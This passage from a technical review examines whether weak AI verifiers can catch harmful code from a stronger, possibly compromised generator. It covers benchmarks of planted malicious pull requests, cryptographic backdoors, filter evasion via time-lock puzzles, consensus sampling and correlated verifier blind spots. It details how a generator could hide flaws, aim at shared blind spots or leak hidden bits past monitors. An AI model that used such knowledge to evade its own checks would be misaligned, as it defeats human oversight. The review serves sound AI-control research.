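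Zhou and colleagues did not test code, which a verifier can run and trace, or deliberately deceptive generators. Their results therefore don't contradict Backdoor Code, but they make it risky to assume that a much stronger generator's faults will be as easy to spot as a weaker one's.

### Tests on changes to real software

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which others review before it becomes part of the project. Pull requests are therefore a natural way to test AI verifiers.

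*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MalPR-Bench, a collection of code changes whose main test has 63 harmful changes and 50 harmless ones. For 44 of the harmful changes, the researchers took a real security fix and left out or reversed part of it. The other 19 recreate cases where a project had fixed a fault incompletely. The harmless changes contain complete fixes, so a reviewer can't do well by rejecting every change related to security. The team's reviewing system, PRGuard, collects related code from the rest of the project, proposes possible faults, and looks for evidence of each before giving a verdict.

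In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) had AI agents write 208 deliberately harmful changes to ten real projects, nearly all in Python, and confirmed with a working attack that each change worked as intended. The table gives the results for changes that reviewers saw whole, in one request.

| Test | Reviewing system | Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalPR-Bench | PRGuard | GPT-5.5 | 32% | 10% |
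| MalPR-Bench | PRGuard | DeepSeek v4-pro | 22% | 8% |
| PRWeaver | OpenCodeReview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58% | Not measured |
| PRWeaver | OpenCodeReview | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | Not measured |
| PRWeaver | Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | Not measured |
| PRWeaver | Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | Not measured |
| PRWeaver | Copilot Code Review | GPT-5.4 mini | 36% | Not measured |
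| PRWeaver | Copilot Code Review | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% | Not measured |

The two sets of miss rates are not strictly comparable. In MalPR-Bench, a miss means that the reviewer didn't block the change. Wang and colleagues also counted a miss when the reviewer complained about something else but didn't identify the planted harm. The MalPR-Bench rates are also rough, since one more false alarm would add two percentage points.

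The reviewing system, meaning the tools around the model, mattered about as much as the model itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 33%, 39% or 44% of the harmful changes, depending on the reviewing system. Replacing it with the more capable Sonnet 4.6 inside Claude Code reduced misses by 12 percentage points. An operator who trusts only a weak verifier can therefore still reduce misses considerably by using a better reviewing system.

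Some reviewers found the fault and let it through anyway. With GPT-5.5, PRGuard correctly described all 37 faults that came from reversing a protection, but blocked only 26 of the changes. It blocks a change only when it can support every important step of its argument with evidence from the project, and otherwise just comments. In PRWeaver, a reviewer accurately described two changes that together weakened a login feature, but mistook them for a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience. A rule that made reviewers refuse more readily would have stopped such changes, but would also have caused more false alarms. In the PRWeaver case, a written policy that settled the trade-off in advance might have been enough.

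Reviewers also sometimes block harmful code without identifying the real fault. On 31 harmful changes, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the real fault in only 16. It did worst on the 14 changes where the fault was something missing, such as a check on who owns a file. It blocked nine of these and identified the real fault in three.

If verifiers refuse harmful code for the wrong reason, they may stop it only once. In the design, the generator receives their reasons, corrects what they complained about and submits the code again. The real fault in the harmful backup script, for example, is a missing check, since it never tries to restore the newest backup. If two verifiers refused the script only because it kept no record of its deletions, the generator could add the record and leave the real fault in place. The second version would then appear to answer every objection.

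### Code review at OpenAI

CodeRabbit found none of the seven faults in that set whose evidence lay outside the changed files. OpenAI has reported a similar need for context. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. A forerunner, OpenAI's 2024 model CriticGPT, pointed out mistakes in code, but Trębacz and colleagues considered it unsuitable for everyday use because it was designed for simpler tasks.

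The newer reviewer can read all of the project's files and run code. When the team gave GPT-5 the same access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the change. For the backup script, the equivalent would be to let verifiers see the state of the storage system as well as the script.

Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that the reviewer checks every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 outside requests a day. Over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive, and inside OpenAI authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments. These reactions and changes are good evidence that the comments are useful, but they don't show how many faults the reviewer misses, because developers can't react to a comment that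 was never made.

OpenAI accepted somewhat more misses in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers stop using a reviewer that is often wrong. That makes sense when the reviewer only gives advice, but a verifier that guards against an irreversible deletion should probably accept more false alarms to reduce misses.

Even false alarms are hard to count. The company hired experienced engineers to judge the reviewer's comments, but they found this difficult for code they didn't maintain. Trębacz described dismissing comments on familiar code, then discovering after an hour's work that the reviewer was right.

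The reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model given different tasks, so this does not test a weaker verifier. Using the same model also creates a risk that both overlook the same things, or that the generator learns to avoid its own checks. The team looks for signs of this by comparing AI-written and human-written code. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. On a set of known faults, the reviewer found a smaller share of those in Codex's code than of those in human-written code, and the share for Codex's code fell faster when the reviewer had less time to think. This agrees with the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics, though the set contained only faults that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed.

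### Verdicts that depend on more than the code

The wording of a prompt can also change a reviewer's verdict on the same code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code with different introductions. One version stressed that recognising safe code prevents needless delays, and another stressed the damage that a missed fault could do. The first version made the models less likely to flag both vulnerable and harmless code. On average, they flagged 25 percentage points fewer of the vulnerable C and C++ functions and 26 points fewer of the harmless ones.

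Earlier verdicts had a similar effect. When the introduction said that an automated analysis had marked the code as vulnerable rather than safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 28 percentage points more of the faults, but its false alarm rate was also 32 points higher. This is a good reason to keep verifiers from seeing one another's verdicts, as the backup example does. An operator should also be careful about telling verifiers not to delay the work.

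In the same experiment, half of the C and C++ functions were vulnerable, and each had a harmless counterpart. When Shahriar and colleagues varied the supposed author of the code, only 49–55% of the functions that the models flagged were vulnerable. Flagging at random would give 50%. The test gave the models short pieces of code without the rest of the project and limited their explanations to ten words, which made it harder than MalPR-Bench. The result still suggests that a verifier with too little context may do little better than guessing.

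People who check AI answers have a related problem, confirmation bias, which is the tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this in people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Showing participants arguments for both possible answers helped when the AI was wrong, but gave no advantage overall.

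In the second study, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This happened whether or not the AI gave them guidance on how to research them.

The participants were people answering general questions, and AI verifiers may not behave the same way. But operators of the design would be in much the same position, because nearly every proposal from the generator will be harmless, which makes it easy to judge the next one harmless too. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether an oversight method does better than simply accepting whatever the AI says. This test is hard to pass when harm is rare, because a verifier that approves everything is almost always right.

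### Accidental bugs and deliberate harm

The best-known recent success of AI code review involved accidental flaws. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside review by AI companies had drawn serious attention to both. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling the discovery "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory".

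PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws for some time. According to Greig, its history went back to a security audit in 2024, but every possible fix seemed likely to cause other problems, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to run an attacker's code. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers working with an OpenAI model then turned the two-year-old bug into working attacks within two weeks. These attacks were a witness, in the sense used earlier, and they persuaded people who had not been persuaded by a general suspicion.

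The PHP case is strong evidence that AIs can find serious faults in code that experts have maintained for decades. It does not give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many other faults the audits overlooked. It also involved some of the strongest models available, whereas the verifiers in this design are deliberately weak.

Nobody intended the PHP flaws to escape notice either. Accidental bugs end up wherever the programmer made a mistake, and reviewers have often seen many like them. A malicious generator can choose where to put a flaw and how to disguise it, and there are theoretical limits to what any verifier could then find. A good score on accidental bugs is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer would catch sabotage. MalPR-Bench, the functions that Shahriar and colleagues used, and OpenAI's everyday reviews mostly measure how well AIs find accidental bugs. Backdoor Code and PRWeaver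 measure how well they find deliberately planted harmful code, but the researchers told a model to plant it.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 applications that people had built by describing them to an AI. Deliberate harm is presumably much rarer than accidental vulnerabilities, which makes an alarm about it more likely to be false.

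### When harm is rare, most alarms are false

Suppose 1 proposal in 10,000 is harmful, and the verifiers together catch 90% of harmful proposals with a false alarm rate of 1%. A million proposals would then turn out as follows.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, which is 0.9%, or about 1 in 112. In general, if p is the share of proposals that are harmful, c the share of those that the verifiers catch, and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

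pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

A better catch rate hardly changes this. Even if the verifiers caught every harmful proposal, only 1 alarm in 101 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or roughly one in 11,000 harmless proposals.

The assumed rates are close to what OpenAI measured for the Codex reviewer that checks risky actions before they run. In 2026 tests by Trębacz and colleagues, it refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped its task, and approved 99.1% of real actions that users had approved themselves. The harmful actions were synthetic because ordinary traffic contained too few real ones. Code review does much worse, since only about 1 alarm in 1,500 would be real at PRGuard's error rates for GPT-5.5.

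If 1 in 10 proposals had an accidental bug, 91% of the same verifiers' alarms would be correct. Developers could reasonably come to trust these verifiers, even though nearly all of their warnings about sabotage were false.

Because a refused script goes back to the generator rather than to a person, a 1% false alarm rate only creates extra work on one harmless proposal in a hundred. The low share of real alarms becomes a serious problem when the operators want to know whether the generator is trying to do harm, because someone would have to investigate about 112 refusals to find one real case. Anthropic's study of permission requests found that people soon stop looking closely when they see a long run of harmless requests.

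For the company with the backups, the ten harmful proposals that get through matter more. About 1 approved proposal in 99,000 is harmful, so an approved proposal is about a tenth as likely to be harmful as an unchecked one. If the generator submitted 1,000 proposals a day, the company would run a harmful one about every 100 days, compared with every ten days if it had no verifiers. Adding verifiers would lengthen that interval only if they caught harmful proposals that the others missed.

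## Can harm be hidden where no verifier could find it?

Tests only measure how often verifiers miss harm that somebody already knows about. No procedure can judge every program correctly, and under common cryptographic assumptions, a program can hide harm from anyone with realistic computing power. These theoretical results don't rule out the design, because its verifiers can insist on short, readable code and refuse the rest.

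### No procedure can judge every program

Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, is that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Behaviour here means what a program does when it runs, such as deleting a file, rather than a feature of its text, such as containing the word *delete*.

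The proof builds on an older result, that no procedure can tell for every program and input whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any script deletes the last usable backup. For any program P and input x, we could write a script that runs P on x in isolation and then deletes that backup. The script reaches the deletion only if P stops, so the checker could tell whether P stops on x. Because no procedure can do this for every P and x, the perfect checker can't exist.

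The theorem doesn't apply to scripts with a time limit. If the system halts every script after an hour, a checker could in principle try every possible input, though in practice there would be far too many.

### The cost of refusing unclear code

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is always right, but a checker can still reject every harmful program, though it must also reject some harmless ones. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, uses this kind of checker for eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the kernel. The checker rejects a program unless it can establish that the program uses memory safely and stops on every input.

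This caution creates extra work for programmers. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that programmers made to get safe eBPF programs past the checker. The most common change, in 27 cases, was to rework a program that was too large or complex for the checker's limits, and one team had to split its code into seven connected programs. The sample includes only programs that had trouble with the checker, so it can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

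In the design, the generator would do this rewriting, probably with little effort. But some useful code has no simple version, and a company whose verifiers approve only what they can follow has to do without it. The company loses more useful code as the capability gap widens. Attaching proofs to the code can make some of it approvable again. *Keel* (2026) reports that proofs allow the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs that it previously rejected.

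Refusing unclear code also works only if the verifier detects when it has failed to understand something. The kernel's proof checker follows fixed rules, but even fixed rules can contain mistakes. *Keel* found 13 previously unknown bugs in this checker, some of which could let unsafe programs through. An AI verifier has no fixed rules, and it might misunderstand the weakened check in the harmful backup script without detecting its mistake, then approve the script.

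### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company is dishonest and returns a model with a backdoor. The model does well on ordinary tests, but anyone with a secret key can change a few details of an application and get it approved. The researchers proved two main results:

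- **Testing is not enough.** A dishonest trainer can put a backdoor into any model so that nobody without the key can find even one input on which it differs from the honest model. This assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes the same.
- **Reading the model may not be enough.** For certain simple types of model, nobody can efficiently detect the backdoor even with the training data and every number in the model. This assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, are hard.

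The first result applies to code. The backdoor checks the input for a valid digital signature, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide that check from someone who reads the model. A backup script built this way would pass any realistic number of tests, because nobody without the signing key could find an input that triggers the backdoor. But a verifier who read the code could see the signature check and ask why a backup script needs it.

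The second result depends on hiding the backdoor in numbers that are supposed to look random. A trained model can contain millions of these, but a short script normally contains hardly any, so the theorem doesn't show that forty lines of plain code can hide a backdoor from a careful reader. It matters if a step installs a trained model. If the backup script used one to decide which files to keep, the verifiers could read every line of the script and still not know when the model would choose badly.

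How a backdoor gets into a model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who can only influence the labels on training examples can't get this kind of protection. If training can teach a model the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule the same way. The defender's examples must include representative examples of the trigger, though, which may be hard to get. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid Kaneko's limit because their dishonest trainer tampers with the random numbers used in training.

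*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem closer to checking code. In its game, an attacker changes a function so that it gives a wrong answer on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, but almost never on other inputs. A defender then sees a function and an input and has to say whether the input is the trigger.

The defender can win if all inputs are equally likely and the function is a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) of moderate size. A rare exception has to sit at the end of an unusually long path, so the defender only has to count the questions along the input's path. For logic circuits in general, no efficient defence works if one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its text reveals little about how it works. The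 circuit result is the strongest of these results against the verifiers, because ordinary programs can do whatever such circuits do. However, its proof needs obfuscated code, which a verifier can refuse as unreadable without knowing what it hides.

### Filters and the models they check

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests to a model or harmful outputs from it. The paper proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful requests from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a long, fixed amount of computation to unlock. The filter can't recognize a harmful request locked this way because only the model runs long enough to unlock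 it.

This result concerns the generator's input, so it isn't a direct objection to weak verifiers, which read the output. The theorem about outputs, which also assumes time-lock puzzles, is in one way worse because it holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. A more powerful verifier therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

But that theorem assumes an unusual measure of harm, one that neither the model nor the filter can consult and that may take far longer to calculate than either can run. The final version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) compares this measure to nature's verdict on an output, and notes that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. Deleting the only usable backup is easy to recognise as harm once someone knows the state of the files, but the long-term effects of a complicated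 business plan are hard to judge.

Locked instructions also do nothing until something unlocks them. If the script unlocks them itself, it has to contain code to unlock and run them, and verifiers can refuse any script that runs instructions they can't read. Otherwise, something already on the company's machines has to unlock them. Hiding a message also takes room, because the method hides it in the many arbitrary choices between equally natural wordings, and a short script in a prescribed style has few of these choices.

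Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that filters fail for some models and some kinds of harm. Their broader conclusion, that an AI's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, would count against any design with separate verifiers, though the theorems don't establish it. Operators can avoid many of the cases where filters fail by restricting what the generator may submit, but they can't promise that the verifiers will safely judge whatever it writes.

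### Clean code on compromised tools

Even clear code can do harm if the tools that process it are compromised. One such tool is the compiler, which translates the source code that programmers write into instructions for the machine. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes altering a compiler so that it added a secret password to the Unix login program. A second alteration made the compiler recognise its own source code and put both changes back whenever someone rebuilt it. Thompson could then remove every trace of the changes from the source code, so that someone who read all of it would find nothing wrong, but the login program would still accept the secret password. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves.

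The harmless backup script has the same weakness, because its safety depends on the tool that restores the newest backup. If that tool always reports success, the script can delete the last usable copy, even though all three verifiers were right about the script's text. Operators need to get such tools from a source the generator can't influence, and to treat a proposal to change one as more dangerous than an ordinary script.

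*Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) extends Thompson's argument to AIs that write code. A compromised model might insert a flaw only when its input meets some condition, such as containing a particular company's copyright notice. As a defence, the paper suggests having several models each write a solution, then choosing the one that the other models would have been most likely to write. The models can calculate this likelihood because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability for each possible next token.

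McDanel averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole text and acknowledges that a small malicious change may disappear in the average. Suppose a script has 300 tokens, and three of them are a thousand times less probable than they would be in a normal script. The average falls only as much as it would if every token were 7% less probable. But the probability of the whole script, which is the product of the token probabilities, falls by a factor of a billion.

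### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that uses the probability of the whole output. It returns an output only if enough models could plausibly have produced it, and doesn't look for harm. It needs k models, an assumed number s of safe ones, and a maximum number of rounds, R, but nobody has to know which models are safe.

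1. Choose one of the k models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have produced exactly that output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k. Accept the output with that probability.
4. If the output is not accepted, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain, which means returning nothing.

A model that plants a hidden flaw may be quite likely to produce the flawed code, while an honest model would almost never write it. The two models would then assign very different probabilities to that code, even if no verifier could find the flaw.

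The safety bound is

risk of the method ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models,

where risk means the probability of an unsafe output for a given request. The bound holds for any definition of "unsafe" that sorts individual outputs into safe and unsafe, and nobody has to write the definition down.

The proof is short for two models and s = 1. Let a and b be the probabilities that the two models give to some output. In each round, the method proposes that output with probability (a + b)/2 and accepts it with probability min(a, b) divided by (a + b)/2. The probability that a round both proposes and accepts it is therefore min(a, b), which is never more than the safe model's own probability, whichever model is safe. Over R rounds, the probability of accepting that output is at most R times the safe model's probability.

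### Two generators and three scripts

Suppose we ask two generators to free up storage space, and each would write one of three scripts. Generator A is trustworthy and rarely makes the dangerous mistake, while Generator B is compromised and makes it more than half the time.

| Script | A writes it | B writes it | Average | Chance of acceptance | Chance of return in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
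| Restores the newest backup, then deletes old ones | 70% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Compresses old backups and deletes nothing | 29% | 11% | 20% | 55% | 11% |
| Checks only that a recent file exists, then deletes old ones | 1% | 59% | 30% | 3.3% | 1% |

Choosing a generator at random and running its script would do harm 30% of the time. One round of consensus sampling returns the harmful script 1% of the time, but it returns nothing 58% of the time. More rounds make an answer more likely but also raise the risk of returning the harmful script.

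| Maximum rounds | Abstains | Returns the harmful script | Safety bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3 | 20% | 1.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 10% |

The operators have to calculate the probabilities themselves by running both models. If B's owner supplied the probabilities and falsely reported 1% for the harmful script, the two figures would match and the method would accept the script every time B proposed it.

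The guarantee is only as good as the safe model. In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) said that multiplying a 5% risk by ten would not be very useful. The method suits harms that an honest model would almost never produce, such as a deliberately hidden vulnerability, but it does little against ordinary carelessness. For example, if A also wrote the weakened check 59% of the time, the method would readily return it.

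The bound also applies to one request at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that unsafe models can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information through each output, where R is the number of rounds. Three rounds allow up to two bits per output, which could add up to 2,000 bits over 1,000 requests.

### When the generators disagree

The method abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. With two models and s = 1, Z is their overlap, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. In the example, it is 30% + 11% + 1%, or 42%. If B never wrote anything that A might write, the overlap would be zero and the method would always abstain. A compromised generator could therefore stop all work, though it could not get its own script through.

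Having mostly safe models prevents this if the safe ones overlap enough. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the method abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, where R is the number of rounds. Getting that limit below 10% takes 22 rounds, which also raises the risk bound to 22 times the safe models' average risk.

Code may overlap much less than 20%. Two honest programmers would rarely write the same hundred lines, and small differences in names and layout multiply as the three suspicious tokens did. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that overlap may shrink exponentially with length, and cite experiments on copyright protection that found very little overlap even between models trained in the same way. Answers with few possible forms, such as yes or no, overlap much more.

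The method's original test avoided this problem because its two honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The test used 30 image requests and a third source that hid a credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned a picture with a hidden number, and with four rounds it never abstained. But with only 30 requests, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies a related rule to language models one token at a time. One version abstained whenever its two reference models had no available next token in common, which could happen in the middle of an animal's name.

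*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the frequent abstentions and proposes a version that always answers. If every round fails, it chooses one of the rejected outputs. Its safety bound treats the chance of every round failing as negligible, which is wrong when the models barely overlap and there are few rounds. Kalai and colleagues proved that no method can reduce abstention without weakening the worst-case guarantee. If two models share no outputs and either could be compromised, a method that always answers will sometimes choose the compromised model's output.

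If the backup company's system abstained, nothing would run and a person would have to decide, which is reasonable for a risky deletion. The need for a second strong generator that is trustworthy would be harder to meet, since the company adopted the design because it had no such AI. A weak verifier can't take its place, because it would assign almost no probability to code that it could not have written.

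To get around this, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small model, which is unlikely to hide anything, write the output itself. Several stronger models give it short hints and may check the result. This would leave a compromised model much less room to hide harm, but the company would get only the code that a small model can write with help.

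## How much do additional verifiers help?

Operators may be tempted to add more weak verifiers because they are cheap, while a second trustworthy generator is hard to find. Extra verifiers help a great deal if their mistakes are unrelated. In practice, AI models often make the same mistakes, and then most of the benefit comes from the first few verifiers.

### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose that each of n verifiers approves a certain kind of proposal with probability a, and that one verifier's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that at least k of them approve is the sum, for every i from k to n, of

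C(n, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i verifiers out of n. For harmful proposals, a is the miss rate. For harmless ones, it is 1 minus the false alarm rate.

Take five verifiers that each miss 20% of harmful proposals and reject 5% of harmless ones. A 3-of-5 rule approves a harmful proposal if three, four or all five verifiers miss it:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

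Requiring all five verifiers to approve lets through only 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of harmful proposals. But it also passes only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of harmless proposals, while 3-of-5 passes 99.9% of them. A 4-of-5 rule is a good compromise here, with a miss rate of 0.67% and a false alarm rate of 2.3%, compared with 20% and 5% for a single verifier. The quorum matters as much as the number of verifiers. If a single approval were enough, the five would approve 67% of harmful proposals, because the generator would only have to get past one verifier.

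### A blind spot that every verifier shares

Now suppose that 5% of harmful proposals fool every verifier. They might all accept a check that a backup file exists as proof that the backup works. If each verifier still misses 20% overall, it must miss 15 of the other 95 in every hundred, or 15.8%. The system's miss rate becomes

5% + 95% × (the chance that the quorum approves one of the others).

| Rule | Harmful approved, independent mistakes | Harmful approved, 5% shared blind spot | Harmless rejected |
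|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 7.9% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.67% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.032% | 5.0% | 22.6% |
| 11 of 21 | 0.10% | 5.0% | Practically none |

Adding verifiers or raising the quorum can shrink only the second term. Every verifier, including any new one with the same blind spot, approves the proposals in the shared 5%, so the miss rate can't fall below 5%. The blind spot also changes which rule is sensible, because going from 4-of-5 to unanimity now lowers the miss rate by about a quarter of a percentage point and raises the false alarm rate by 20 points.

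Testing the verifiers one at a time wouldn't reveal any of this, since each has a miss rate of 20% in both cases. Operators have to compare the verifiers' verdicts on each proposal. In a test with 100 known harmful proposals, there is only about a 3% chance that five independent verifiers would all approve the same one. With the shared blind spot, all five would approve about five of the 100. The rate could rise above 5% if a generator discovered the blind spot and aimed for it.

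### Programs written separately fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they hoped to make critical systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the programs vote on each result. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently, in an experiment recounted in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). Working from the same specification and without communicating, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

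Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed a screening test. Two or more of these failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many contained the same mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

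Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the individual programs' failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173. Most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two members were wrong on each of those inputs.

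*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with twelve models and 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming language, and changing the prompt made almost none. An operator who runs one model five times with different instructions should therefore expect little variety in how the runs fail.

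The overlap was also worse on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. This is a problem for the backup company, because its policy matters most in the unusual case where nearly every backup is damaged.

### How alike are AI judges?

Models' judgements overlap too, although judging a program is a different task from writing one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

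A verifier has only two possible verdicts, so two wrong verdicts on the same proposal are always identical. What matters is how often verifiers go wrong on the same proposals. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA, which for simple yes-or-no verdicts comes down to

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

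Two verifiers that are each right 80% of the time would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of proposals. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made mistakes more similar to each other's. They also had nine models judge other models' answers, and every judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model but 67% of those from a larger Llama model, even though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A verifier from the generator's own family is therefore a poor choice.

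Nogueira and colleagues found that the weaker models' programs overlapped the most, and the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. If mistakes instead became more alike as models improve, weak verifiers might have an advantage, because their blind spots should vary more. Code may differ from multiple-choice questions in this respect. Until someone measures this for verifiers reviewing code, operators shouldn't count on weaker verifiers to make more varied mistakes.

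*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6.

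The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. More elaborate vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one with independent errors. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped either, and the three most similar pairs were all made up of models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

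Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli treats the majority answer of 100 people as correct, and people disagreed about many items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli cautions that the overlap may differ in code review. The 5% blind spot in the table corresponds to a correlation of only 0.21 on harmful proposals. If the verifiers' correlation were 0.39 and came entirely from a single shared blind spot, about 9% of harmful proposals would get past every verifier.

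### Finding the shared mistakes

A verifier can also share a blind spot with the generator. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes this with a model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985. Let b be the chance that the generator introduces a certain flaw in a task, and t the chance that the verifier misses the flaw. The share of tasks in which a flaw gets through is

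average b × average t + the covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive if both AIs tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose half the tasks are hard. The generator introduces a flaw in 20% of hard tasks and 2% of easy ones, and the verifier misses 50% of the flaws in hard tasks and 5% of those in easy ones. Multiplying the average rates, 11% and 27.5%, gives an estimate of 3.0% for tasks with a missed flaw. The true figure is 5.05%, because most flaws occur in hard tasks, where the verifier misses more of them.

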